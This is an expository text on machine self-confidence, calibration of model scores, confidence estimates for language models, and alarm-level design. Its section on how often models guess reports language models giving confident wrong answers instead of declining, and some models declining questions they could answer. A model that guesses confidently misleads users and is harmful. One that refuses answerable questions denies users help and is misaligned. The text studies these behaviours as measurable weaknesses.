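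Suppose a drone's detector gives a 60% chance of a person in each of two photographs. The first shows a dark shape in fog. The detector was trained on thousands of foggy photographs, and about 60% of those with shapes like this one did contain a person. The operator should wait a few seconds for a closer picture, which may show whether the shape is a person. The second photograph is sharp but shows a snowfield, and the detector was trained on hardly any pictures of snow. Another sharp picture of the same scene will probably not help. The operator should disregard the 60% and judge the photograph by eye, and the developers should collect pictures of snow.

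One way to tell the two cases apart is to train several versions of the detector and compare their answers. Five versions might give the foggy picture probabilities of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62%, and the snowy one 20, 35, 60, 90 and 95%. Both sets average 60%. For K versions with probabilities $p_k$ and average $\bar p$, the total uncertainty, measured as a variance, splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2$$

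The left side is 0.24 for both pictures. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each version, and the second measures how much the versions disagree. Disagreement accounts for almost none of the 0.24 in the foggy case and for 0.087, more than a third, in the snowy one. A display that shows only the average leaves out the information the operator needs to choose between waiting and distrusting the model.

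### Confidence in a whole task

A supervisor deciding whether to send out a robot needs to know whether it can do the job under today's conditions. A system's estimate of this is called its machine self-confidence. This is broader than a probability for one photograph, because it covers a whole job in which the robot will make hundreds of decisions.

Hutchins and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. They wanted to show operators the limits of an autonomous system's competence, including gaps in its perception and decision-making. They modelled the system as a chain running from sensing through planning and checking to action, and displayed its self-confidence on a "Trust Annunciator Panel", named after the panels of warning lights in cockpits and control rooms. The weakness was that, as *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) points out, experts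 had to assign the confidence values in advance for every scenario the system might meet.

In a 2016 master's thesis at the University of Colorado Boulder, Matthew Aitken proposed computing the values instead. Nisar Ahmed, Brett Israelsen and colleagues developed the idea into a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains the framework with the example of a delivery truck that carries doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck's software has a model of the roads and the gang's movements, a set of rewards and penalties, and a solver that searches for a good plan. A human supervisor who does not know how the software works approves or cancels each run. The framework breaks self-confidence into five factors.

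| Factor | Question for the delivery truck | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | If the truck follows its plan, will the results be good enough? | Yes, from −1 to 1 |
| Solver quality | Is the plan close to the best that a stronger solver would find? | Yes, from 0 to 2 |
| Model quality | Do the roads and the gang behave as the model predicts? | Yes, from 0 to 1 |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Has the software understood what the supervisor wants? | None yet |
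| Past experience | How did this truck, or others like it, do on similar runs? | None yet |

To compute the expected outcome, the software simulates the run many times and adds up the rewards in each simulation. The supervisor or designer sets a minimum acceptable total. Let U be the average amount by which the simulated totals exceed the minimum, counting runs that fall short as zero, and L the average shortfall, counting the successful runs as zero. In the simplest version of the formula, the factor is

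$$I_O = \frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

A value of 1 means that every simulated run met the standard, −1 that none did, and 0 that gains and shortfalls balance. The factor is not a probability of success. In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, a system has an even chance of beating the standard by 25 points or missing it by 5. U is then 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the factor is 0.67. A system with a 95% chance of beating the standard by 10 points and a 5% chance of missing it by 38 also has a factor of 0.67 (U is 9.5 and L is 1.9). A supervisor who sees only the factor can't tell whether a system has an even chance of a small shortfall or a small chance of a large one.

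If only success or failure matters, a variant of the formula replaces U and L with the probabilities of success and failure. The factor is then 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success, so a 60% chance becomes 0.2. Anyone who read 0.2 as a 20% chance of success would cancel a run that was more likely to succeed than fail.

Solver quality compares the rewards from the truck's plan with those from a "trusted" solver that has more computing time. A score of 1 means the two do equally well, and lower scores mean the truck's solver does worse. The truck cannot run the trusted solver on the road, so the researchers trained neural networks on 341 randomly generated road networks to predict how well the trusted solver would do. The score can show that a solver is inadequate for a given problem. On a map with 13 intersections, a solver that looked nine steps ahead was good enough to serve as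 the trusted solver. On a map with 45 intersections, solvers that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 steps ahead.

The formula for model quality comes from *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024). While the robot works, it compares what it observes with what its model predicted and computes a "surprise index", the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the model predicts the robot's position with a normal distribution, a robot exactly where the model expects it to be scores 1, and one that is two standard deviations away scores about 0.05. The software tracks several quantities and takes the lowest score. When that score falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present state and reports a new expected outcome. Without such updates,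 a confidence estimate made before the start would be out of date as soon as debris fell across the route.

How to merge the factors into a single score remains open. Israelsen and colleagues suggest showing them separately or reporting the lowest. At least two of them are worth keeping apart, because if the solver stops before it has found a decent plan, the expected outcome may be −1. That forecast is correct for the plan, but a supervisor may think the roads are too dangerous when the truck's solver only needed more time.

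### Whether the reports help supervisors

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people recruited online supervised the doughnut truck. They saw a map and approved or cancelled each run, with a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck and a light one for cancelling. Some also saw a verbal report of the expected outcome, the solver quality or both, and a control group saw neither. Those who saw both completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust.

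Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could drive it themselves, let it drive or abort the task. Before some tasks, the robot reported its expected outcome in words, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. These reports were based on 100 simulations for some participants and were random for others. Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. They also aborted more often, so part of the improvement came from giving up on tasks that looked hard. Aborting may have been wise, since it lost three points and a failure lost five.

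The main weakness is that the test of failures left out the random reports. Any message about confidence might make people more careful, so only a comparison with random messages can show that the content mattered. Israelsen and colleagues report similar findings from another experiment that did include this comparison. The reports barely changed trust here either. They produced no significant increase, and trust depended heavily on how well the robot drove.

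A small driving-simulator study supports the view that the accuracy of displayed confidence matters. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts varied how closely a semi-autonomous car's displayed confidence matched its actual reliability. Their 20 drivers made more correct decisions about taking over, and trusted the system more, when the two matched.

Recent work has extended whole-task confidence to other machines. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies the expected-outcome factor to aircraft that fly beyond their supervisors' sight. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) concerns robots run by large, general-purpose neural networks. In its online study, 101 participants received a description of a task and the robot's performance, then answered separate questions about whether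 they expected success, whether they would feel comfortable with the robot doing the task in their own home, and whether they had enough information to judge. Separate questions are useful because someone may believe a success rate of 80% and still not want the robot to carry glassware.

### Conditions that the model leaves out

The hardest case for machine self-confidence is a danger that the designers never put into the model. Suppose high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush where escape is difficult. Israelsen and colleagues use this example to show what past experience could add, but it also shows the weakness of the other factors. The truck's model includes only a gang that chases trucks, so the truck escapes easily in simulation and the expected outcome may be close to 1. Solver quality may also be high, since the trusted solver plans against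 the same model of the gang. The supervisor then sees high confidence on both factors and approves a run that ends in an ambush.

Model quality offers some protection, because the model assigns a low probability to a gang sitting still. But the mismatch can be detected only once the truck is under way, and by then it may be too late to turn back. The designers also choose which quantities the software compares with its predictions. If the danger lies in something they did not include, such as a weakened bridge, every measurement can look normal until the bridge gives way. The five versions of the drone's detector have the same limitation, since they were all trained on the same photographs and may agree on a wrong answer.

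Another approach is to list the assumptions behind the design and have the software check each one during the task. This catches some failures that a simulation cannot, but Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex system rests on so many assumptions that nobody can list them all in advance. A violated assumption also does not always matter; for example, the truck may get through because the gang's motorcycles have broken down.

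The designer can at least display the conditions under which the confidence holds. Israelsen and colleagues give the example that the truck can avoid the gang on a particular road network over 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h and with its roadside sensors between 0 and 30 °C. A supervisor who knows that it is 38 °C outside can then discount a high score, even if the software does not account for the effect of heat on the sensors.

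## Turning a model's output into a probability that holds

Most detectors and AI models produce a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance. Of the bags an aid scores at 0.9, 90% might hold a threat, or only 70%. Developers can find out only by comparing the scores with known outcomes. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Calibration matters when someone acts on the number. A security officer who uses an inflated p in the contingent criterion model will accept too little evidence and treat too many harmless bags as threats.

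### Comparing stated and observed frequencies

Developers keep some labelled cases, whose true state they know, out of the model's training. They run the finished model on these cases, group the cases by stated probability, and count the events in each group. If the counts don't match the stated probabilities, they correct the scores, then test the corrected scores on another batch of labelled cases. This last test is needed because almost any correction looks good on the cases used to make it, but it is tempting to skip because labelled cases are expensive.

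Suppose the first comparison covers 1,000 cases.

| Stated probability | Cases | Events | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 200 | 140 | .70 | .20 |
| .6 | 300 | 165 | .55 | .05 |
| .2 | 500 | 100 | .20 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. The points of a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Here the right-hand point falls well below it, so the system is overconfident at its highest stated probability.

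The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \text{observed}_k - \text{stated}_k \rvert = 0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.055$$

Some of this may be chance, because observed frequencies vary from sample to sample. Even a perfectly calibrated system would score about .017 on 1,000 cases like these. Chance could explain the five-point gap at .6 but not the 20-point gap at .9.

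The weighting is a bigger problem for alarms, because the most important level usually has the fewest cases. If only ten of 1,000 cases reach the alarm level, and four of them are events when the displayed probability implies nine, that level adds only .005 to the average error. The system can look well calibrated overall even though most of its alarms are false. Developers of a likelihood alarm should therefore report the observed frequency of events at every level and use the average as a supplement.

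The Brier score judges each case separately. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A stated probability of .9 scores .01 if the event is present and .81 if it is not. The system in the table scores .205. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

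### Why a calibrated score can be useless

In the table, 405 of the 1,000 cases are events. A system that displayed .405 for every case, regardless of its sensor readings, would have a calibration error of zero, but it would be worthless because the operator could not use it to tell one case from another. The same would be true of an airport aid that displayed "1% chance of a threat" for every bag, if 1% of bags contained threats.

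The Brier score exposes such a system, because it also rewards separating the cases. With $w_k$ for a group's share of the cases, $s_k$ for its stated probability, $o_k$ for its observed frequency and $\bar o$ for the base rate, it splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (s_k - o_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar o)^2 + \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

For the table this comes to .009 − .045 + .241 = .205. The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. The second measures how far the groups differ from the base rate, and the third is the score for stating the base rate every time. The overconfident system in the table therefore scores better (.205) than always stating the base rate (.241), even though the latter is perfectly calibrated. Perfectly correcting the system's calibration would remove only the .009, and any further improvement would require a detector with a higher d′.

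### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling corrects all the scores with a single number. Developers convert each probability into log-odds, divide by a "temperature" T, and convert back:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability toward .5, and one below 1 moves them toward 0 or 1. Developers choose the temperature that makes the held-out outcomes most probable. The method needs few labelled cases and suits a model that is equally overconfident in its high and low probabilities.

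The system in the table exaggerates in only one direction. The best-fitting temperature is about 1.46, which turns .9 into .82, .6 into .57 and .2 into .28. This improves the top group but worsens the bottom group, which was exactly right. The expected calibration error rises from .055 to .069, while the Brier score falls slightly, to .202. Platt scaling, a related method, adds a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down, which helps when the errors are mostly in one direction, as they are here.

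Isotonic regression makes only one assumption about the shape of the error, which is that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Developers sort the held-out cases by score and write down the outcomes, for instance 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, they pool the two and give both their average. Here the fourth value is lower than the third, so the sequence becomes 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. They repeat this until the sequence never falls, and a new case gets the value at its score's place in the final sequence. Applied to the table, the method gives .70, .55 and .20. It is unreliable with few cases. In the six-case example, the 100% chance of a fault at the top rests on two cases, which are too few to justify giving an operator that figure.

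Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, used isotonic regression to correct the scores of an acoustic alarm for vehicles hidden behind the corner of a blind junction. A vehicle was approaching out of sight in 42 of the 83 recordings, which came from a roof-mounted array of 56 microphones. They split the recordings into five parts and corrected the scores in each part with a regression fitted to the other four. The expected calibration error fell from .167 to .034.

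This alarm was well calibrated, but its frequent false alarms would still make it unpleasant to use. At the main setting, it detected 88% of the hidden vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view, but it also raised 107 false alarms per hour, or about one every 34 seconds. (That rate is based on only six minutes of audio without a hazard, and its 95% interval is 19 to 214.) Temperature scaling and isotonic regression change the scores but never reverse the order of two cases, so if a harmless case scores higher than a dangerous one, neither correction can rank the dangerous one higher.

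Ensembles, such as the five versions of the drone's detector, change the scores themselves. Developers train each version from a different random start or on a different sample of the data, then average the probabilities. If three versions give a bag .99, .95 and .40, the average is .78, a more sensible figure than the .99 the first version would have displayed alone. An ensemble takes several times as much computing as a single model.

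Averaging does not guarantee calibration, though, and it can make a system underconfident. Suppose two versions each give a case a probability of 80%, based on different evidence. The combined evidence justifies more than 80%, but the average is still 80%. So developers should check the ensemble's output against held-out cases too, and correct it if necessary.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

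Sometimes the operator needs to know which of several faults has occurred. Split conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the true one at a rate chosen in advance. The following steps apply it to a system that names the faulty part of a machine, with a rate of 90%.

1. Developers train the model and hold out 99 labelled faults.
2. For each of these, they compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true fault. A true fault that the model considered 70% likely scores .30, and one that it considered 5% likely scores .95.
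3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For n cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new fault, the system lists every part whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off is .85, the list contains every part with a probability of at least .15. When the model gives the pump 70%, the valve 20% and the sensor 10%, the operator sees "pump or valve". When it gives the pump 96%, the operator sees only "pump".

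The proof does not depend on how good the model is. If the new fault comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, which puts the true fault on the list. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its lists are longer.

The 90% is an average over cases, though operators can easily mistake it for the probability that the list in front of them contains the true answer. Suppose four photographs in five are clear and the rest are foggy. The lists could contain the true answer for 97% of the clear photographs and only 62% of the foggy ones and still average 90%. An operator who relied on the 90% figure for a foggy photograph would have good reason to feel misled. The guarantee also averages over the random draw of held-out cases. With 99 of them, the true long-run rate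 at a given installation is typically within about three points of 90%.

When threats are rare, a guarantee averaged over all bags can hide missed threats. The airport aid that never sounds would easily meet a 90% guarantee while missing every threat. Developers can avoid this by computing separate cut-offs for threats and harmless bags, which gives each group its own guarantee. For a rate of 95% among threats, they need at least 19 labelled threats, and many more to get short lists and a steady rate. How well people work with such lists depends on the form of the display.

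### When events are rarer than in the test

A calibration holds for the mix of cases developers measured it on. That mix is often unrealistic because dangerous events are rare, so developers gather extra ones to have enough for training and testing.

Suppose events make up 30% of the cases in the developers' data, as they did in the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, and 88% of top-level alerts are true. If events make up 1% of cases where the system will be used, what share of top-level alerts will be true there?

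Odds make the calculation simple. In the collection, the odds of an event after an alarm are .88/.12, or 7.33. Before the alarm they were .30/.70, or 0.43. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 17.1, which means that an event is 17.1 times as likely as a non-event to set off the alarm. This ratio is a property of the detector and does not depend on how many events there are. At the site the odds before the alarm are .01/.99, or 0.0101, so the odds after it are

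$$17.1 \times 0.0101 = 0.173$$

Odds of 0.173 correspond to a probability of 0.173/1.173, or about 15%. A display that still showed 88% would be 73 percentage points too high, even though the developers had measured everything correctly.

In general, with π for the base rate,

$$\text{odds}_{\text{site}} = \text{odds}_{\text{test}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{site}}/(1-\pi_{\text{site}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

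The fraction on the right is 0.0236 in this example, and it applies to every level and every score.

| Probability where 30% of cases are events | Probability where 1% are events |
|---|---|
| .50 | .02 |
| .88 | .15 |
| .99 | .70 |
| .997 | .89 |

For an alarm to have a nearly 90% chance of being true at the site, its evidence must be strong enough to indicate near certainty in the test. The correction takes one multiplication and no retraining, but it requires the local base rate. If events make up 2% of cases instead of 1%, 26% of the alarms are true; if they make up 0.5%, only 8% are. Records of confirmed events are the obvious source for this rate.

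The formula assumes that events and non-events still look the way they did in the test and that only their proportions have changed. Xu and Sankar's experiment suggests what happens when this assumption fails. They first set the threshold and the score correction at four junctions and applied both at the fifth, using a classifier that had already been trained on other recordings of the fifth junction. The system caught 86% of hidden vehicles with 97 false alarms per hour, about as good as before, and they concluded that calibration transfers to a new junction with almost no loss. When they retrained the classifier without the fifth junction's recordings, detection fell to 76%, false alarms rose to 282 per hour, and at one junction the system caught one vehicle out of six.

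Their claim about calibration may be right, but for the new junction they report detections and false alarms, not calibration errors. When the listening car was moving, its own noise reached the microphones, and the alarm detected only 29% of the vehicles. Multiplying odds cannot correct for this, because the likelihood ratios themselves have changed. The developers would have to collect labelled cases under the new conditions and start again.

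### How sure is a language model?

When a language model answers a question, the event of interest is usually that the answer is correct. The model has no single built-in score for this, so developers must construct one.

A confidence estimate can come from the probabilities that the model computes while writing. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives longer answers lower scores, since ten tokens at 90% each come to 35%. Averaging them avoids that, but the result still depends on the wording as much as the content, because "Paris" and "the French capital" split the probability of the same answer. To reduce the effect of wording, developers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

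*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares these choices for a small DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters on school science questions. With one of the prompts, the Brier score was .58 for adding up the tokens' log-probabilities, .43 for averaging them and .36 for the true-or-false question. Stating 50% for every question would have scored .25. Anyone who took this model's uncorrected token probabilities at face value would therefore have done worse than with no information. The probabilities may still rank the answers usefully, so it makes sense to first fit a correction, such as temperature scaling, on a held-out share of the questions.

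Another option is to ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. Users find this natural, but small models do it badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when asked only for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Correction can't make these percentages useful because they hardly vary. Isotonic regression, for example, would replace them with the model's overall accuracy for every question. The spread of the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better, so the network apparently contains information that the stated percentage doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), as described in the same article, found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions.

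Developers can get more information from a model's stated confidence by also looking at the other numbers it might have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model begins its confidence with "0." and the developers read the probabilities of all ten possible next digits. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95. If the model gives 60% to a 9, 30% to an 8 and 10% to a 5, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.88. If the model had just written the most likely digit, it would have stated 0.9 in this case and in many others with quite different alternatives.

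A third method needs no access to the model's internals. Developers ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the most common answer appears. If seven answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and it fails when the model has learned a mistake, because the model will then give the same wrong answer all ten times.

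Studies from 2023 and 2024 disagreed about which method is best. Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence over sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues favoured agreement over stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation: which method performs best can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

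*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three approaches on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and found small differences between them. The correlation with correctness was .31 for agreement, .21 for stated confidence and .19 for the true-or-false probability. With so few questions, each correlation could be off by more than .25, so their order means little. Stated confidence did best on another measure, the share of errors left when the system answers only the questions on which it is most confident. On 50 competition mathematics problems, all the methods were weak. The model got almost everything wrong and gave a usable confidence figure on only three problems. Those figures averaged 92%.

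None of these correlations would justify letting an operator accept a confident answer without checking it. They also come from a small model that OpenAI has since replaced, and a current model may do better. A team that wants to display a model's confidence has to run the held-out comparison on its own model, with the kind of question it will be used for.

Training can make a model's confidence better or worse calibrated. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. It proposes asking the model beforehand how likely it is to get a question right, comparing this estimate with its success over repeated attempts, and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tested its own fine-tuning method, which reduced the calibration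 error of agreement-based confidence from .176 to .097 on questions like those used in training, and from .305 to .182 on unfamiliar kinds of question. The error on unfamiliar questions after training was still about as high as the error on familiar ones before it, so an operator who brings the model an unusual problem gets a less reliable number.

### How often models guess

A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. This works like a two-state alarm with a threshold, because the model either answers or says it does not know, and the user does not learn how close the decision was.

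The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures where leading models set that threshold. It asks them difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering, and counts wrong answers, partial answers and refusals separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{refusals}}$$

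It is how often a model guesses when it cannot give the correct answer. The rates for late 2026 come from the same page and from two of the firm's reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
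| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for it and 92% for its predecessor, on an earlier version of the test. The rate can also change within one model, as the two rows for Gemini 4 Carbon show.

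These guessing rates are not calibration errors, because calibration compares a stated probability with an observed frequency and the guessing rate involves no stated probability. A model that answers all of 100 questions, states 60% each time and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated, but its guessing rate is 100% because it answered all 40 questions that it did not get right. A model that answers only 20 of the 100, states 99% each time and gets 16 right has a guessing rate of 5%, because it answered four of the 84 questions that it did not get right, but its stated confidence is 19 points too high.

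The guessing rate also doesn't tell users how far to trust an answer. It is calculated over the questions the model fails, just as a false alarm rate is calculated over harmless bags, but a user who has an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are correct. Published figures allow an estimate of that share for some models. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% of the questions right and guesses on 11% of the other 42%. That is about five wrong answers per 100 questions, so roughly 93% of its answers are correct. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) of 48. With a guessing rate of 50%, this implies about 65 right and 17 wrong, or 79% correct. Opus guesses more than four times as often as Carbon when it cannot answer, but it also answers more questions correctly.

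Models guess partly because of how developers score them. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test that rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones gives laboratories a reason to train models to attempt every question. The firm's index, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. Under that rule, a model should answer only if its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital that considered a wrong answer nine times as bad as no answer would want a threshold of about 90%, so no single test can set the right threshold for every user.

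Declining to answer can prevent false answers, but a model may also decline questions that it should answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found two small models with the same measured knowledge, each matching the facts on 38.8% of its questions. One gave false answers 30% of the time and the other 59%, mainly because the first declined more often. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question that it should have declined, but also 36% of those that it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family, declined 92% of the questions that it should have declined and only 6% of the answerable ones. The newer model is better at distinguishing what it can answer from what it can't, although a test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked the older one higher.

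## Setting the number of alarm levels and their thresholds

To turn a system's calibrated probabilities into alerts, the designer has to choose how many levels the alarm has and how strong the evidence must be for each. These choices depend largely on how serious the consequences of misses and false alarms are.

### Where acting starts to pay

If a needless response costs 1 and a miss costs C, the earlier rule for an operator who cannot check an alert is to act when the probability p of an event satisfies

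$$p > \frac{1}{1+C}$$

When a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, the cut-off is 1/21, or 4.8%.

For example, a detector with a d′ of 2 might examine 10,000 cases, of which 1% are events. Its scores for non-events and events are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The designer sets thresholds at 1, 2 and 3, so the system stays silent below 1, gives a lower warning between 1 and 2, a higher warning between 2 and 3, and an alarm above 3.

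| Level | Score | Events | Non-events | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Above 3 | 16 | 13 | 54% |
| Upper warning | 2 to 3 | 34 | 212 | 13.9% |
| Lower warning | 1 to 2 | 34 | 1,345 | 2.5% |
| Silence | Below 1 | 16 | 8,329 | 0.2% |

With C at 20, the operator should act on alarms and upper warnings and ignore lower warnings. Acting on every alert would lead to 1,571 needless responses and 16 misses, a weighted total of about 1,888. Acting only on alerts at or above threshold 2 would lead to 225 needless responses and 50 misses, a weighted total of about 1,225.

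A two-state alarm with its threshold at 2 would also cost 1,225. This operator gains nothing from the likelihood alarm, because they respond to the lower warnings as they do to silence and to the upper warnings as they do to alarms. The likelihood alarm's large improvement over a two-state alarm set at 1 comes entirely from moving the point at which the operator acts.

The best position for that point follows from the detector's curves. At a score of x, an event is $e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$ times as likely as a non-event to produce the score. Combining this with the base rate π and the cost rule gives

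$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi C}$$

For this detector, x* is 1.80 and the cost is 1,197, only 2% less than with the threshold at 2. Small errors in placing the threshold therefore do little harm, which matters because nobody knows C exactly.

Designers can also solve the formula for C to find the value at which an existing threshold would be best. A threshold at 1 is best if a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless response, one at 2 if it is 13 times as bad, and one at 3 if it is less than twice as bad. A team that has never agreed on how bad a miss is may find it easier to say whether one of these ratios is absurd.

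### When a further level changes the response

Extra levels help only if they change what someone does. One reason to respond differently is that the cost of a miss varies. Suppose C is 20 for half of the cases and 100 for the other half, perhaps because the second half occur at night, when nobody else would notice the fault. The best single threshold is then 1.25, at a cost of 2,406. An operator with the four-level system can ignore lower warnings by day and answer them at night, which reduces the cost to 2,191. But if only the time of day matters, a two-state alarm could do just as well by using a clock to switch thresholds. The extra levels are useful when the operator has information about the cost of a miss that the system lacks.

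Operators may also have their own evidence. Suppose the operator looks at every case with a d′ of 1, makes errors independent of the machine's, and follows the contingent criterion model perfectly. When C is 20, the approximate costs are as follows.

| Thresholds | Number of levels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,320 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 1.65 (the best single threshold) | 2 | 1,150 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1,230 |
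| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1,080 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 1,070 |
| None (the operator gets the exact score) | Unlimited | 1,020 |

In this example, the position of the thresholds matters more than their number. A three-level alarm with thresholds at 1 and 3 does worse than a two-level alarm with its threshold at 2, because its middle level combines cases with a 13.9% chance of an event and cases with a 2.5% chance. Warnings at that level are true 4.2% of the time, which is so close to the 4.8% cut-off that the operator has to decide almost entirely from their own weak evidence. Moving the upper threshold from 3 to 2 separates cases that call for different responses and saves about 150. Adding the fourth level after that saves about 10 more.

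A cross-check offers a response between acting and ignoring. Suppose that looking at the underlying data costs K and always reveals the truth. Acting without a check costs 1 − p on average, and ignoring the alert costs pC. Checking is therefore the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{K}{C} < p < 1-K$$

When K is 0.5 and C is 20, the operator should check any case with a probability between 2.5% and 50%, ignore cases below that range and act at once on cases above it. Wiczorek and Manzey proposed this division of labour, and the designer can support it by setting the thresholds at scores of 1.47 and 3.30, where the best response changes.

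The saving is small, though. The three-level system costs 979, and a two-state alarm set at 1.47 costs 982 if the operator checks every alert. Only about 15 of the 10,000 cases score above 3.30, so the alarm level rarely saves a check. It could still be worth having where a check takes ten seconds that the operator cannot spare, because this calculation leaves out the delay.

These examples suggest starting from the responses available to the operator. If the stakes are fixed and the operator has no other evidence, one threshold is enough for choosing whether to intervene. An operator who can also check before acting can use two thresholds, to separate ignoring, checking and acting. Adding a level that doesn't call for a different response gives the operator more to learn.

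### The conservative two-state alarm in Berlin

Operators don't respond ideally, although all of this assumes that they do. Anna Zirk, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2019) compared four alarm systems in an experiment with 60 students in Berlin, using the chemical-plant simulation from Manzey's earlier experiments. The students again did arithmetic while deciding whether to repair containers they could not inspect.

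Every system used the same detector, with a d′ of 1.7, and 30% of the containers were faulty. A two-state alarm, a three-level system and a four-level system each had a low first threshold, and 43% of their alerts were true overall. The remaining system was a two-state alarm with a conservative threshold, set at the four-level system's middle threshold. After the same kind of practice as in the earlier experiments, the students judged 100 containers without feedback.

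Zirk and colleagues ranked the 59 participants with complete data from lowest to highest on each measure. The table gives each group's average rank, so a low number means few misses or low joint sensitivity, depending on the measure.

| System | Share of warnings true | Share of alarms true | Average rank, misses | Average rank, joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, low threshold | No warnings | 43% | 34.7 | 13.7 |
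| Three levels | 29% | 88% | 39.9 | 23.0 |
| Four levels | 18% and 50% | 88% | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Two-state, conservative threshold | No warnings | 69% | 14.0 | 51.6 |

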